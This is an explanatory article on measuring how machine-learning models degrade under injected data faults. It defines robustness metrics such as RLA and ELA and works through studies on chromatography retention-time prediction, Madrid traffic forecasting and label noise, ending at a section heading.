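# Measuring how machine-learning models degrade under injected data faults, and comparing their vulnerability

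## How a fault-injection experiment works

A machine-learning model is a computer program that gets its behaviour from examples. A developer feeds a large set of records to a training algorithm, which adjusts the model until its outputs fit those records. The developer then tests the model on records that weren't used in training. Real records contain many mistakes, because sensors drift and people mistype, and these mistakes can make the model worse. Researchers use fault injection to find out how much worse. They take data they have reason to trust, deliberately damage it in a known way and to a known extent, and measure how the model's performance changes.

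Data that is already damaged is less useful than data with injected faults, because nobody knows exactly which entries are wrong or what the model would have scored without them. Some faults are also too rare to study by waiting for them to occur.

### Data faults

*Software Framework for Data Fault Injection to Test Machine Learning Systems* (Nurminen, Halvari and colleagues) uses the term *data fault* for a problem in the data that a system learns from or receives later in use. Database researchers define much the same thing more strictly. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) defines a data error as a mismatch between the intended and the actual representation of something in the real world. Three of the five examples below come from its small table of employees. Suppose their employer wants a model to predict who will resign within a year. Each row of the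 table is a record, columns such as salary are the features from which the model predicts, and the answer, "left" or "stayed", is the label.

- Wrong label: someone who resigned in March stands in the table as "stayed".
- Missing value: John Taylor's hire date is blank, though he certainly has one.
- Wrong feature value: Jessica Jones's salary reads −65,000 instead of 65,000.
- Repeated record: the same Jessica Jones appears a second time as "Jessica J."
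- Removed record: one employee's row disappears when the firm merges two files.

Repeating or removing rows makes the dataset as a whole wrong, even though every remaining row may be correct. A removed row leaves no trace in the table. Missing values can also be hard to spot. One employee in the catalog had given no tax number when the firm hired him, and the cell contains a plausible-looking placeholder.

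Unlike a data fault, a hardware fault, such as a bit in memory that flips from 0 to 1, corrupts the computation even though the input data were correct. In *TensorFI*, Chen, Narayanan and colleagues (2020) corrupt the results of operations inside a running model and assume that its inputs are correct. Data faults also differ from attacks, because an attacker searches for a change to an input that will fool a particular model, while data faults are not chosen to cause errors.

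### The procedure

To get a baseline, researchers split the data into a training set and a test set, train the model and record its score, A0, before injecting any faults. The data may already contain errors, because researchers can rarely be sure that every record in a large data set is correct. In *Machine Learning Data Suitability and Performance Testing Using Fault Injection Testing Framework*, Rahal, Ahmed and Samuelsson (2023) used measurements from analytical chemistry. They discarded incomplete records, shuffled the rest, set 20% aside for testing and tuned their models before injecting faults. Tuning matters because, in a poorly tuned model, it is hard to tell a weakness to faults from one that was already there.

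Next they choose a fault and its severity, or how much of it to inject. *CURED* (Chandler, Jäger and colleagues, 2026), a web demonstration of tools that damage and repair tables, specifies an error by its type, rate and mechanism. The type is what happens to a cell, such as a number coming out ten times too large because it was recorded in the wrong unit, or a typist hitting *j* instead of *h*. The rate is the share of cells with errors. The mechanism determines where the errors fall. They may fall completely at random, depend on another column, as when one department never fills in hire dates, or depend on the very value they spoil, as when the best-paid employees leave their salary blank. Two experiments that each blank out 20% of the salaries can therefore do quite different harm, because when the best-paid employees' salaries are missing, the remaining salaries are no longer a fair sample.

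The researchers then make faulty copies of the data, leaving the original unchanged. If they inject one fault at a time, as Rahal and colleagues did, they can attribute a drop in the score to that fault. They can also raise the severity in steps and plot the score against it, which gives a degradation curve. In the chemistry study, each step removed another 10% of the training data until only 10% remained. Software now automates much of this process. *PuckTrick* (2025) describes a library that injects errors at a specified percentage. The library can also add errors to only the intact parts of a faulty copy, so that the 20% copy can keep the faults of the 10% copy. *How Data Quality Affects Machine Learning Models for Credit Risk Assessment* (2025) uses the same library and formally specifies each kind of fault, which makes the experiment repeatable.

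To study faults in training, researchers then train a new model on each faulty copy and test it on the untouched test set. To study faults in use, they keep the model trained on clean data and damage only the test inputs. Faults in training distort the rule that the model learns, while faults in use leave that rule intact but apply it to bad inputs, so a model that handles one kind well may not handle the other. Some faults fit only one design. Wrong labels, for example, can harm a model only during training, because a model in use receives no labels. Flipping labels in the test set would make the measured accuracy wrong without changing the model.

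Researchers then score each model. The score at severity *x* is Ax, so A20 is the score with 20% faults. One run is not enough, because the result depends partly on which records receive the faults. There are more than 10²⁰⁰ ways to choose 200 of 1,000 labels to flip, and one draw may hit records that hardly matter while another hits the few examples of a rare case. Training usually involves chance too. Researchers therefore repeat the whole procedure with new random choices, ideally giving every model the same faulty copies. They have grounds for ranking the models only after these repeats. Rahal and colleagues likewise examined each model separately before comparing them.

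### What a score is

Classification models are usually scored by accuracy, the share of test items they classify correctly. Accuracy can be misleading when most items belong to one class. If 95 of 100 employees stay, a model that always predicts "stays" is 95% accurate but never identifies a leaver. AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, avoids this problem. For a model that gives each employee a risk score, AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen leaver has a higher score than a randomly chosen stayer, with ties counting half. A perfect ranking gives 1, and random guessing gives 0.5, as does always predicting "stays". But AUC depends only on the ranking, so if a fault raised every risk score by the same amount, AUC would not change, while accuracy could fall sharply because the model would now predict that everyone will leave.

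Models that predict a number need other scores, such as mean squared error (MSE), the average of the squared differences between the predictions and the true values. If the true values are 10, 12 and 14 minutes and the model predicts 11, 12 and 12, the errors are 1, 0 and −2, their squares add up to 5, and the MSE is 5/3, or about 1.7. Squaring gives large errors extra weight. A higher MSE means worse predictions, so the MSE rises when faults damage the model.

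R², the coefficient of determination, compares the model with a baseline that always predicts the average of the true values. Here the baseline predicts 12 each time. Its squared errors add up to 8 and the model's add up to 5, so R² is 1 − 5/8, or about 0.38. A perfect model has an R² of 1, a model that only matches the baseline has 0, and a worse one has a negative R². On a fixed test set, R² is 1 minus the MSE divided by the variance of the true values, so R² and MSE always rank models the same way, even though one may seem to change much more than the other.

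### Four things to measure

Suppose a classifier reaches 90% accuracy when trained on clean data. Researchers retrain it five times, each time flipping a different random 20% of the training labels. The resulting accuracies are 84%, 86%, 80%, 85% and 85%.

The score under faults is their mean, 84%. Someone who expects about that many wrong labels and can't correct them can expect roughly this performance. The score alone doesn't show whether the faults reduced performance, since a mediocre model might score 84% on perfect data.

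The accuracy drop is the clean score minus the score under faults, here A0 − A20 = 90 − 84 = 6 percentage points. On its own, the drop is a poor guide to choosing a model. A classifier that falls from 60% to 58% loses only 2 points but is still the worse choice. Researchers have therefore also divided the drop by the clean score (relative loss of accuracy, RLA) or divided the error rate under faults by the clean score (equalized loss of accuracy, ELA). The drop is also a net figure. It is 6 points whether faults make six answers per hundred newly wrong, or make ten newly wrong and four newly right. The accuracy delta (AD) distinguishes these cases by counting only the newly wrong answers.

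The third measurement is the run-to-run spread. The five scores differ from their mean by 0, 2, −4, 1 and 1. The squares of these differences add up to 22. Dividing by 4, one less than the number of runs, gives a variance of 5.5, and its square root is a standard deviation of about 2.3 points. The spread matters to a user who will train the model only once, on one set of faulty records, because that user's score may differ from the mean. If the researchers had stopped after one run, they could have reported a loss as small as 4 points or as large as 10. Most of the spread comes from the one bad run at 80, and five runs are too few to show whether such runs are common. The standard deviation also reflects only the sources of randomness that the researchers varied. If they redraw the flipped labels but keep the same test set, it doesn't include the variation that comes from the choice of test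 set.

The fourth, stability across faults, requires testing more than one kind of fault. Suppose this model loses 6 points to wrong labels, 5 to missing values and 7 to repeated records, and a second model loses 1, 2 and 15. Both lose 6 on average. An owner who doesn't know which fault to expect may well prefer the first model, but one who faces only wrong labels should take the second, other things being equal. Stability alone doesn't make a model good, because a model that loses 20 points to every fault is perfectly stable.

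### From circuits to data

Engineers were injecting faults into computers long before anyone did it to training data. A dependable machine may run for years without failing, as Benso and Di Carlo (2011), in *The Art of Fault Injection*, point out, so whoever wants to see how it copes has to bring the failures on. Arlat, Aguera and colleagues (1990) did so physically, on a prototype of hardware and software, in *Fault Injection for Dependability Validation*. Three years later Arlat, Costes and colleagues (1993), in *Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems*, described such a test by four sets, whose initials spell FARM. The scheme carries over to data with little strain:

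| Set | Testing a computer | Testing a model with data faults |
|---|---|---|
| Faults (F) | a bit flipped at a chosen place and moment | 20% of the training labels flipped |
| Activations (A) | the inputs that the machine processes meanwhile | the training run and the test records |
| Readouts (R) | the machine's logged behaviour | the model's answer to every test record |
| Measures (M) | figures computed from the log | mean score, drop, spread |

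Recording readouts separately from measures lets a researcher work out later which answers changed, which is impossible if only the accuracy of each run was saved. In *Benchmarking Safety Monitors for Image Classifiers with Machine Learning*, Ferreira, Guiochet and colleagues (2021) applied FARM to image classifiers and logged each classification and its confidence before computing any metric. They also separated noise and severe sensor failures from inputs crafted to deceive the classifier.

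Older fault-injection research also raised the concern that injected faults may not resemble real ones. Arlat, Crouzet and colleagues (2003), in *Comparison of Physical and Software-Implemented Fault Injection Techniques*, discuss *fault representativeness*, the plausibility of injected faults compared with actual ones. Benso and Di Carlo complain that experimenters often pick a fault because their equipment can inject it, and that the single bit flip is popular partly because it is the easiest. Flipping labels uniformly at random may also be chosen for convenience rather than realism. One response, in *Towards Practical Benchmarking of Data Cleaning Techniques* (2025), is to train language models to produce errors that mirror the patterns in real tables.

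A second source of the method is mutation testing, a software-testing technique in which a developer makes many slightly broken versions of a program, called mutants, for instance by replacing a plus sign with a minus. A mutant is "killed" if some test gives a different result on it than on the original, and a good set of tests kills many. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *DeepMutation*, extended this to deep learning. They repeated, mislabelled, removed, reordered or added noise to training data, retrained the model, and checked whether the test set exposed the difference. Because they were assessing the quality of the test set rather than the robustness of the model, they discarded mutants with too high an error rate, which a study of robustness would need to keep. *Taxonomy of Real Faults in Deep Learning Systems* (2019) lists 92 kinds of real fault, only 6 of which had a matching mutation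 operator at the time. Four of those six concern training data, so the mutations of training data were comparatively realistic.

Nurminen and colleagues at the University of Helsinki built a program called dpEmu for running fault-injection experiments. The user describes the structure of a data set and attaches filters that add faults such as snow, blur or sensor drift, each with a parameter for severity. The program then runs every chosen model at every severity, and a setting determines whether the models train on clean or faulty data. In one trial, the group tested four object detectors, which locate and name things in photographs, on damaged pictures. Accuracy fell as the damage became more severe. The models' ranking stayed the same under blur, rain and snow, with MaskRCNN the most accurate. As resolution fell, however, RetinaNet rose from third place to overtake both models ahead of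 it. The group calls these results tentative. It also declined to name the most harmful fault, because no common scale relates an amount of snow to a loss of resolution.

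## Chromatography data: two models, two faults and three metrics

Rahal and colleagues tested their framework, FIUL-Data (Fault Injection for Undesirable Learning in input Data), on a problem from drug chemistry. Antisense oligonucleotides are short, chemically modified strands of DNA or RNA that can influence chosen genes, which makes them promising as drugs. Making one also produces many impurities that closely resemble it. To separate them, chemists pump the mixture through a column whose filling holds some compounds back longer than others. The time a compound takes from injection to exit is its retention time, which helps chemists identify it. Laboratory runs are slow and expensive, and a model that predicts retention times from a compound's make-up would reduce the number of runs needed.

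The data come from Karlstad University in Sweden. During a run, the chemists gradually raise the share of organic solvent in the liquid, which drives out the compounds that cling to the column. They did this over 11 minutes for the first data set, G1, and over 44 minutes for the second, G3. Without incomplete records, G1 has 876 compounds and G3 has 870. The models' input for each compound is a row of numbers giving how often each of the four bases (A, C, G and T) and each pair of neighbouring bases occurs, the length of the strand and the number of sulfur atoms. Compounds stay in the column longer in G3, where small changes in laboratory conditions matter more, and the group regards G3 as the noisier set.

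The group compared gradient boosting with support vector regression. Gradient boosting builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. Support vector regression fits one smooth function to all the data and ignores errors below a small threshold.

### Two ways to remove records

In this study, a mutator is code that damages the data. The first mutator deletes training records at random in steps of 10% until only 10% remain, leaving the test set unchanged. With an 80/20 split, G1 has about 700 training records, so the last model is trained on about 70. Each step must remove 10% of the original set, because removing 10% of the remaining records each time would take 22 steps to get down to 10%.

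The second mutator removes records of only one class of compound, also by 10% a step. These are strands that have lost a sulfur atom, which chemists mark with the suffix "-P=O". This fault changes the composition of the data as well as the amount, so it can show whether a model depends on one kind of record.

After each step the group refitted both models and recorded test R², test MSE and training R². Training R² measures how well a model reproduces the records it learned from, so a high value alone is weak evidence that the model will predict new records well. If training R² stays high while test R² falls, the model is overfitting, meaning it memorises its training records instead of learning a rule that carries over to new ones.

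When the group plotted the two models together, after looking at each one's own curves, they showed the relative change in each metric instead of its value. These are the main results they report:

| Data set and fault | Gradient boosting | Support vector regression |
|---|---|---|
| G1, random removal | test R² between 0.80 and 0.82 throughout | test R² steady until 60% is gone, then down to 0.74 |
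| G3, random removal | test R² at most 0.92, steady until 70% is gone | test R² at most 0.91, steady until 70% is gone |
| G1, one class removed | test R² 0.86 to 0.98, MSE 0.017 to 0.203 | MSE 0.018 to 0.029 |
| G3, one class removed | MSE down to 0.9 after step 2, then a 73.7% fall after step 6 | MSE down to 1.31 after step 2, then a 79.7% fall after step 6 |

Under random removal, the models differ most clearly in G1. Boosting performs almost as well after losing nine tenths of its training data, while support vector regression gets noticeably worse in the last few steps. In G3 the two models behave similarly. Both begin to overfit once 60% of the records are gone, and their test error rises steeply after the seventh step.

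### Numbers that don't fit together

In their first experiment, Rahal and colleagues found the highest test R² and the lowest MSE at the sixth iteration, and they infer that 30% of the data was enough for the best performance. But elsewhere they equate the fifth iteration with the removal of 50%, so the sixth should leave 40%, or about 280 records in G1 instead of 210. They also mention ten iterations, although nine removals already reduce the data to 10%. Counting the undamaged set as the first iteration would give ten, but then the fifth would have lost only 40%.

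The slip matters less than the small size of the effect. Boosting's test R² on G1 varies by only 0.02, from 0.80 to 0.82. One of ten nearly equal scores has to be the highest, and there is no reason to expect the same iteration to score highest again. The data do support a weaker claim, that removing most of the training records reduced boosting's performance on this test set very little, which is useful to a laboratory that pays for every measurement.

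The class-removal results on G1 have bigger problems. The group describes the two models as similar, with boosting slightly ahead, but in the printed ranges the worst MSE is 0.029 for support vector regression and 0.203 for boosting, seven times as high. An upper limit of 0.29 for support vector regression would fit the description better, so perhaps the decimal point is misplaced. The group also reports that boosting reached its highest test R², 0.98, with 30% of the class left, which contradicts its statement that both models performed worst with 90% and 30% left.

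### Is MSE the more sensitive metric?

In the plots of relative change, MSE varies widely while test R² barely changes. The group concludes that MSE is more sensitive to data mutation and recommends it for testing resilience. MSE does change more, but this follows from how the two metrics are defined and would hold for almost any fault.

The definition of R² ties it to MSE. If V is the variance of the true retention times in the test set, then

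R² = 1 − MSE/V, or MSE = V × (1 − R²).

On a fixed test set, the variance of the targets, V, is constant, so R² and MSE can each be calculated from the other. Suppose R² falls from 0.92 to 0.90, a drop of about 2%. MSE then rises from 0.08V to 0.10V, an increase of 25%. Both metrics are computed from the same predictions under the same faults. MSE seems to react more strongly only because the change of 0.02 is divided by 0.08 instead of 0.92.

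For small changes, the relative change in MSE is R²/(1 − R²) times the relative change in R², with the opposite sign. This factor is 11.5 at an R² of 0.92 and about 4.6 at 0.82, the R² of boosting on G1. At 0.5 the two metrics change by the same proportion, and below that R² changes more than MSE. For example, a drop in R² from 0.2 to 0.1 is a 50% decrease, but it raises MSE by only 12.5%. If the group had tested poor models, the same reasoning would have led them to recommend R².

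A more sensitive metric would be valuable if it made the effect of a fault easier to tell from chance variation. On a fixed test set, MSE has no such advantage over R², because it scales the effect of the fault and the noise by the same factor, V. For example, if retraining the model moves R² up and down by 0.01, MSE moves by 0.01V.

MSE and R² still have different advantages. The square root of the MSE (RMSE) is in minutes, so a chemist can see directly whether the error is small enough to tell two compounds apart. R² has no unit and measures how much better the model is than guessing the average. Only training R² adds information to the other two metrics, because it is calculated from different records.

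The identity also provides a check on published results. *Prediction of Retention Time in Larger Antisense Oligonucleotide Datasets using Machine Learning* (Rahal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports RMSE and R² for four models on the same data sets. Dividing a model's squared RMSE by 1 − R² recovers V. On G1, boosting, random forest and a single decision tree all give about 1.13, but support vector regression gives 1.41, although all four used the same test records. If its RMSE is right, its R² should be about 0.83 rather than the reported 0.861. The reported figures make it worse than boosting by RMSE but better by R², which can't happen on one test set. On a third data set, G2, with a 22-minute gradient, all four models give a V of about 4.2.

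### When the test set changes too

The identity holds on every test set, but V differs between test sets. When V changes, MSE and R² can lead to different conclusions, and both conclusions can be correct.

*Enhancing Machine Learning Performance through Intelligent Data Quality Assessment* (Rahal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) sorts the compounds into three clusters by measurement quality, strand length and amount of sulfur, and scores a model on each cluster separately. From one G1 cluster to another, RMSE rises from 0.57 to 0.71 minutes, while R² falls from 0.78 to 0.03. R² falls mainly because the retention times lie much closer together in the second cluster. Their variance V is about 1.5 in the first cluster and 0.5 in the second, so guessing the average already works quite well in the second and leaves little for the model to explain. In G2, the two metrics rank two clusters in opposite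 order. One cluster has an RMSE of 0.598 and an R² of 0.855, while the other has a higher RMSE, 0.701, but also a higher R², 0.889.

RMSE and R² also rank boosting's performance on G1 and G3 in opposite orders. In the retention-time study, Rahal and colleagues describe the models' performance on G3 as poor, and boosting's RMSE is higher there, at 1.18 minutes against 0.44 on G1. But its R² is also higher on G3, at 0.925 against 0.830, because retention times vary far more in G3.

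It is unclear whether the second mutator left the FIUL-Data test set unchanged. Rahal and colleagues mention that they controlled the share of the "-P=O" class in both the training and the test set after splitting. This suggests that they thinned the class before splitting the data, in which case every step had a new test set. The results for boosting on G1 also suggest that the test set changed. On a fixed test set, V is constant and the highest R² must belong to the lowest MSE. But an R² of 0.98 with an MSE of 0.017 gives a V of 0.85, while 0.86 with 0.203 gives 1.45, and rounding can't explain the difference. Either the test set changed between steps or at least one of the four numbers is wrong.

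A changing test set could also explain the oddest result in the study, the fall in MSE by three quarters or more in a single step on G3. It would be surprising if deleting a few dozen training records reduced a model's error that much. But the error in G3 comes almost entirely from a handful of compounds. In the retention-time study, Rahal and colleagues list the six G3 test compounds, out of 173, that support vector regression missed by more than a minute. The worst two predictions were off by 10.6 and 7.4 minutes. An RMSE of 1.08 minutes over 173 compounds means that the squared errors add up to about 202, and these two compounds contribute 167, or 83%.

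All six had lost a sulfur atom, so they belong to the class that the second mutator removes. If one step happened to remove the worst two from the test set, MSE would fall by about four fifths without any improvement in the model. This is a conjecture, because the 2023 test set may have contained different compounds, but it fits the reported falls of 79.7% and 73.7% well. It also fits the group's remark that R² was stable in the same experiment. An 80% cut in MSE would raise R² from 0.92 to about 0.98, which would look like a small rise on a chart.

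The group concluded from the G3 curves that the models perform better when the "-P=O" class is smaller, but the test may simply have become easier. Keeping a single test set throughout and reporting the error separately for compounds with and without the suffix would check this.

### Relatives on both sides of the split

The first mutator doesn't have this problem, since its test set is fixed, but its results depend on how closely the test compounds resemble the training compounds. Rahal and colleagues point out this danger and write that up to three compounds may derive from the same original one. The later description of the data, in the retention-time study, implies much larger families of about 19 records each, because the 876 records come from only 45 full-length compounds and the shorter strands left as each loses one base after another.

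Members of a family can have almost the same retention time. One strand in G1 takes 7.901 minutes, and the same strand with one fewer sulfur atom takes 7.869, about two seconds less. The next shorter strand takes 7.624. A typical model error on G1 is around 0.44 minutes, so a model that was trained on one of the first two strands and predicted the same time for the other would be far more accurate than either of the two models is on average.

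The group shuffled the records before splitting them so that every kind of compound would appear in both the training and test sets. As a result, nearly every test compound has relatives in the training set, and some of these remain even after the mutator has deleted many records. If all families were the same size, a test compound would still have four or five relatives in training after 70% of the training records had been deleted, and fewer than 1% of test compounds would have none. After the last step, which leaves 10% of the training set, about 20% would have none. The scores hold up over roughly the same range of deletions, which may well be because a few relatives are enough for a decent prediction.

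Whether this counts as a flaw depends on what the model is for. The test closely resembles the task of a chemist who has measured part of a family and wants to predict the rest. Someone designing a new drug has no measurements of related compounds, and for that purpose the study probably overstates both models' robustness. Putting each family entirely in the training set or the test set would show how robust the models are in the second case, and removing whole families step by step would show how many different compounds a laboratory needs to measure.

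### How far the comparison goes

Rahal and colleagues conclude that boosting copes better with small training sets. The evidence is fairly good on G1, where the other model's score of 0.74 is well below every boosting score. But on G3, the two models' best test R² values differ by only 0.01. The group reports no repeated runs, so it is unclear how much the scores would change with another shuffle.

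Some indirect evidence suggests that they would change enough to matter. In the 2023 experiments, boosting beat support vector regression on G3 in almost every iteration. In the retention-time study, Rahal and colleagues report the lower test error on the complete G3 data for support vector regression, 1.08 minutes against 1.18. The two studies may have used different splits and settings, and because a few compounds account for so much of the error, the results could depend heavily on which of them are in the test set.

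Plotting relative change adds a smaller problem, which is that the more accurate model can look more fragile even when a fault harms both models equally. After the second step of class removal on G3, boosting had an MSE of 0.9 and support vector regression had one of 1.31. If a fault then added 0.2 to both, boosting's MSE would rise by 22% and support vector regression's by only 15%.

Whether the first mutator injects a fault is also debatable. Researchers who study image classifiers also remove training records and count the loss as a fault. But when records are removed at random, those that remain are correct and still form a fair sample. The experiment then produces a learning curve, a plot of performance against the amount of training data, read from more data to less. The second mutator more clearly injects a fault, because it leaves a data set that misrepresents the compounds.

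Neither mutator reproduces the errors that the group lists as typical of chromatography: lopsided signal peaks, weak signals, and retention times that differ when chemists repeat the run. Retention-time errors would be easy to inject realistically, because the data-quality study by Rahal and colleagues contains the necessary figures. In each G1 cluster, the middle half of the compounds had retention times that agreed to within about 0.02 minutes between two runs. A few differed by more than 5 minutes. A mutator could draw errors from that distribution, leaving most records almost unchanged and making a few badly wrong. This would test whether either model can withstand wrong measurements, which removing correct ones can't do.

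### Typing errors in Madrid traffic data

A Spanish group did corrupt the values themselves. In 2024 Méndez, Benito-Parejo and Merayo, in *Testing the Robustness of Machine Learning Models Through Mutations*, compared five models that forecast the hourly traffic on the Paseo de la Castellana in Madrid 12 hours ahead. They chose this road partly because its data set of 31,380 observations contained very few errors to begin with. They then injected four kinds of mistake into the training features:

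- a decimal point in the wrong place, so that 18.27 becomes 182.7 or 1827;
- a missing value that someone has filled with zero, the previous value or the average so far;
- a wrong sign;
- a wrong digit in the whole-number part.

They changed 500, 5,000 or 20,000 cells (0.059%, 0.59% or 2.36% of the total), with equal numbers of each type of mistake. The test data stayed clean. For each model they measured the percentage change in MSE and in mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the errors. They ran the experiment ten times at the lowest severity and four times at each of the other two, and reported standard deviations.

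Random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, was the most robust. Its scores didn't get worse until 20,000 cells were wrong, when MAE rose by only 2.0% and MSE by 3.8%. Linear regression's scores barely changed with 500 wrong cells, but MAE rose by 4.3% and MSE by 5.0% with 5,000, and both increases almost tripled with 20,000. An LSTM, a neural network designed for sequences, was the most fragile at every severity. Two LSTM variants, one that reads each sequence in both directions and one that adds convolutional layers to pick out local patterns, were in between.

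MAE and MSE are more informative together than MSE and R², because on a fixed test set MSE determines R² but not MAE. If every error of a model grew by 2%, its MAE would rise by 2% and its MSE by about 4%, which is close to what happened to the random forest. For linear regression, a uniform 4.3% increase in errors would have raised MSE by almost 9%, but it rose by only 5%, so the faults must have enlarged its small errors proportionally more than its large ones.

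There are several reasons to be cautious about the ranking. Méndez and colleagues note that linear regression performs badly on this data even without faults, and a model whose error is already large can look more robust when degradation is measured as a percentage change. They also gave the recurrent layers of their neural networks 50 units instead of the 500 in their earlier work, and suggest that the LSTM's sensitivity to its settings may be one reason for its weakness. The bidirectional LSTM did better with 5,000 wrong cells than with 500, which they attribute to overfitting and chance. To save computing time, they simulated the highest severity by changing 2,000 cells in a random tenth of the data, after checking that results scaled. The models at that severity therefore also had far fewer records to learn from.

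The Madrid group, unlike the one in Karlstad, always injected all four mistakes together. This resembles what a careless typist might do to a real data set, but we can't tell from the results which mistake did the damage. Moving a decimal point two places can make a value a hundred times too large, whereas filling in a missing value with the previous hour's may be almost right. In about 10% of cases the mutation changed nothing, for instance when a zero replaced a zero.

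## Label noise and the equalized loss of accuracy

In the Madrid traffic study, linear regression may have looked fairly robust only because its forecasts were poor from the start. Any measure based only on the drop in performance has this weakness. Sáez, Luengo and Herrera (2015), in *Evaluating the classifier behavior with noisy data considering performance and robustness*, examine it for label noise, meaning wrong labels in training data. They argue that a classifier handles noise well only if it is accurate on clean data and loses little accuracy when labels are wrong. They propose a single number that covers both.

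### The Bayes-based measure and RLA

An older measure, which Kharin and Zhuk proposed in 1994, compares a classifier with the best one possible. Even the best rule makes mistakes, because records with identical features can have different labels. Of two employees who look the same in the table, one may resign and the other stay. The Bayes error, E, is the lowest error rate that any rule can reach. If Ex is the classifier's error rate after training with noise at severity x, the measure is

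(Ex − E) / E.

With a Bayes error of 5% and an error rate of 12% under noise, the measure is 7/5, or 1.4. A classifier that was already inaccurate without noise rightly gets a bad score. But to calculate the Bayes error, researchers must know the probabilities that produced the data, and with real data they rarely do.

*TabPFN* (2025) describes a simulation that compares three classifiers with the best possible rule. The TabPFN neural network matched that rule after training on more than 2,000 clean records, and did slightly worse with noisy labels. Linear discriminant analysis, which draws straight boundaries, did poorly where the best boundary was curved, so its gap from the best rule reflects this poor fit as well as any harm from the noise.

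The relative loss of accuracy (RLA) avoids the Bayes error by comparing the classifier with itself:

RLA = (A0 − Ax) / A0.

Sáez and colleagues had used RLA themselves and still consider it adequate for studying a single classifier, but they object to using it to compare classifiers. If two classes are equally common, a classifier that flips a coin is right 50% of the time however many training labels are wrong. Its RLA is 0, a perfect result, and any useful classifier that loses a fraction of a point of accuracy scores worse. Weak classifiers tend to lose little accuracy because they have learned only crude patterns, which leaves little for the noise to disrupt.

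RLA also turns negative when accuracy rises under noise. In one of the paper's hypothetical examples, one classifier improves from 80% to 88% and another from 30% to 38%. Their RLAs are −0.10 and −0.27, so the second seems more robust, even though it is wrong most of the time. Negative losses also occur in practice, sometimes because of the experiment's design. *Robustness of Probabilistic Models to Low-Quality Data* (2025) reports that accuracy on ImageNet, a set of 1.28 million photographs, rose slightly when half the training labels were wrong, and attributes the gain to the extra computation used to train the models on noisy labels.

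### ELA

The equalized loss of accuracy (ELA) replaces the drop in the numerator with the whole error rate under noise:

ELA = (100 − Ax) / A0.

Adding and subtracting A0 in the numerator shows how the two measures are related:

ELA = (A0 − Ax + 100 − A0) / A0 = (A0 − Ax)/A0 + (100 − A0)/A0 = RLA + (100 − A0)/A0.

The second term depends only on clean accuracy and equals the ELA at zero noise. A classifier that stays perfect under noise has an ELA of 0, while the coin-flipper has an ELA of 50/50, or 100%. Sáez and colleagues describe ELA as a pessimistic version of the Bayes-based measure, which replaces the unknown best classifier with a perfect one.

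Two pairs of models show how the measures differ:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under noise | RLA | ELA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 78% | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| B | 95% | 88% | 7.4% | 12.6% |
| C | 92% | 90% | 2.2% | 10.9% |
| D | 98% | 90% | 8.2% | 10.2% |

Model A scores better than model B on relative loss of accuracy (RLA) but worse on equalized loss of accuracy (ELA). Most people would choose B, which is ten percentage points more accurate under noise. A's ELA is 27.5%, and 25 points of that come from errors it made before noise was added to the labels.

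C and D are harder to judge. Both end at 90%, and D has the better ELA despite losing four times as many points. For a given accuracy under noise, a higher clean accuracy always lowers ELA, even though it means a larger loss. ELA is therefore the error rate under noise, adjusted in favour of models that do well on clean data, and not a measure of robustness in the ordinary sense.

The adjustment for clean accuracy is usually small. One more point of accuracy under noise lowers ELA by 1/A0, whereas one more point of clean accuracy lowers it by only about ELA/A0. At an ELA of 10%, a point under noise therefore changes ELA about ten times as much. But the adjustment can still decide a close comparison. If D fell to 89.5% instead of 90%, its ELA would be 10.7%, still better than C's, even though D would be less accurate than C under noise and would have lost more accuracy.

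Whether D should rank above C depends on how sure the user is about the noise level. If the data really contain that many wrong labels, C and D both score 90%. If the true share may be lower, D is a sensible choice, since it does better on clean data and probably also with a little noise. A researcher who wants to separate robustness from accuracy needs another measure, such as effective robustness, which compares a model's score under faults with the score expected from its clean accuracy. ELA and RLA both use only net accuracy, so unlike the accuracy delta, they can't show how many correct answers turned wrong.

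### A decision tree against a support vector machine

Sáez and colleagues compared the two measures on C4.5, which builds decision trees, and a support vector machine (SVM), which draws a boundary between classes. They expected C4.5 to tolerate noise better because it prunes branches that may fit only errors. An SVM's boundary depends on the few training records closest to it, so one wrong label among them can move the boundary.

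The experiments used 32 public data sets and changed 10% of the training labels at random to another class. To measure accuracy, they split each data set into five parts, tested on each part after training on the other four, and did all this five times.

| | C4.5 | SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Mean clean accuracy | 81.28% | 82.24% |
| Mean accuracy with 10% wrong labels | 80.37% | 78.50% |
| Mean RLA | 1.15% | 4.57% |
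| Mean ELA | 27.8% | 31.2% |
| Data sets with the higher clean accuracy | 12 | 20 |
| Data sets with the higher accuracy under noise | 16 | 16 |
| Data sets with the better RLA | 23 | 9 |
| Data sets with the better ELA | 16 | 16 |

Relative loss of accuracy (RLA) and equalized loss of accuracy both favour C4.5 on average, as expected, but they disagree on 13 of the 32 individual data sets. On the "vowel" data, for example, noise reduced the SVM's accuracy from 99.3% to 87.1% and C4.5's from 78.6% to 74.9%. C4.5 therefore has a much better RLA, even though it is 12 points less accurate than the SVM under noise.

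On the "german" data, the SVM comes close to being a real example of a coin-flipping classifier. Noise lowered its accuracy only from 66.44% to 66.42%, an almost perfect RLA of 0.0003. But 70% of the records belong to one class, so always predicting that class would have been more accurate than the SVM, with or without noise. The SVM has the better RLA here, but C4.5 has the better ELA.

The results support the case against RLA but are weaker evidence for ELA, because on all 32 data sets the classifier with the better ELA is also the one with the higher accuracy under noise. Comparing accuracy at 10% noise would have been enough to choose between the two classifiers, without either measure. The closest result was on "spambase", where C4.5 had an accuracy under noise of 91.32%, against 91.20% for the other classifier, and an ELA of 0.0938, against 0.0940 (lower is better).

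Mean ELA is also a poor measure of the effect of noise in this experiment. ELA is RLA plus a term for clean errors, and only 1.15 of C4.5's 27.8 points reflect a loss of accuracy. Nearly half of the gap between the two mean ELAs comes from one data set, "car", on which the SVM reached only 65% accuracy without noise, less than the 70% it would have scored by always predicting the most common class. The SVM had the same settings on every data set, and they evidently didn't suit this one.

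C4.5 improved under noise on seven data sets, but the gains are small. On "hayes-roth", which has 160 records, its gain of 1.2 points is about two records. The paper doesn't report how much results varied between runs, so some of these gains, and some of the narrower wins, may be due to chance.

### The same disagreement in regression

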